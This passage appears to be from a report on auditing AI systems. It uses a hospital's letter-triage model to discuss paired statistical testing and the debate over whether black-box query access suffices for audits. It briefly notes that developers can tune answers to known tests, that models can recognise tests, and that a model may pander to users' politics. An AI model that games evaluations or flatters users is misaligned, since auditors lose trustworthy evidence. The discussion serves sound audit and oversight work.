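The hospital could also run a paired test by taking 200 urgent letters written in English, having the usual service translate them into another language and back, and scoring both versions. Suppose 24 letters become routine only after translation and 6 are routine only in the original. McNemar's test gives (18 − 1)² ÷ 30, or 9.6, well above the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. This would be good evidence that translation lowers scores, and the hospital wouldn't need to know what happened to any patient. Clinicians would still have to read the 24 letters to see whether the translation lost information or the model handled the wording badly.

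### Whether querying the model is enough

The hospital can do all of this without seeing inside the model. Whether such access is enough for a serious audit is disputed. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that it is not, for several reasons:

- There are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors find only the failures their tests happen to trigger.
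- A model can pass simple statistical tests for discrimination while its internal reasoning remains biased.
- A developer who knows the tests can adjust the answers without fixing the underlying problem.
- Auditors can't test parts separately, such as a filter that changes the model's output.
- The results offer little help in finding the cause or fixing it.

They give the example of checking whether a model panders to users' political views. Auditors who can only query the model can collect examples in which it doesn't pander. With access to its activations, they could check whether it represents the difference between a liberal and a conservative user. If it doesn't, that is stronger evidence that it won't pander.

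Casper and colleagues also want auditors to have *outside-the-box* access, meaning information about how the developer built and tested the system, including its documentation, training data and internal test results. To protect trade secrets, auditors could run their tests through a restricted interface, work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or sign confidentiality agreements like those financial auditors sign.

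*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) offered a partial reply later that year. It treats the ability to query a system as the minimum for an informative audit, and argues that queries provide concrete evidence about the particular system, work on any kind of model, and carry fewer risks than deeper access. It leaves open when auditors need deeper access. Its claim that query results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice seems too strong, since models can recognise tests and suppliers can switch models.

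The evidence partly supports both positions. Karvonen and Marks found the hiring gaps with queries alone, but needed access to activations for their most reliable fix. They identified and neutralised patterns linked to race and gender, which reduced the gaps to less than 2.5 percentage points in every test. However, Li and colleagues' experiments showed that full access doesn't guarantee an explanation.

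In the Obermeyer study, researchers found the gap by comparing the program's scores with health records, and they could explain it because they knew the program predicted costs. They didn't need to examine its internal calculations. This suggests that information from outside a model, such as what it was built to predict, may sometimes be more useful than its weights, and a supplier can share much of it with less risk.

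Some later arrangements, such as the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, have gone beyond queries, although that investigation had limits too. The hospital has less bargaining power than a well-known evaluator, but it could use its contract to ask for the most useful facts: what the supplier trained the model to predict, how many of the training letters were translations, and whether the supplier has compared error rates for translated and untranslated letters. For example, if the supplier trained the model on how quickly past patients got appointments, and patients with translated letters used to wait longer, the model may have learned to make them wait.
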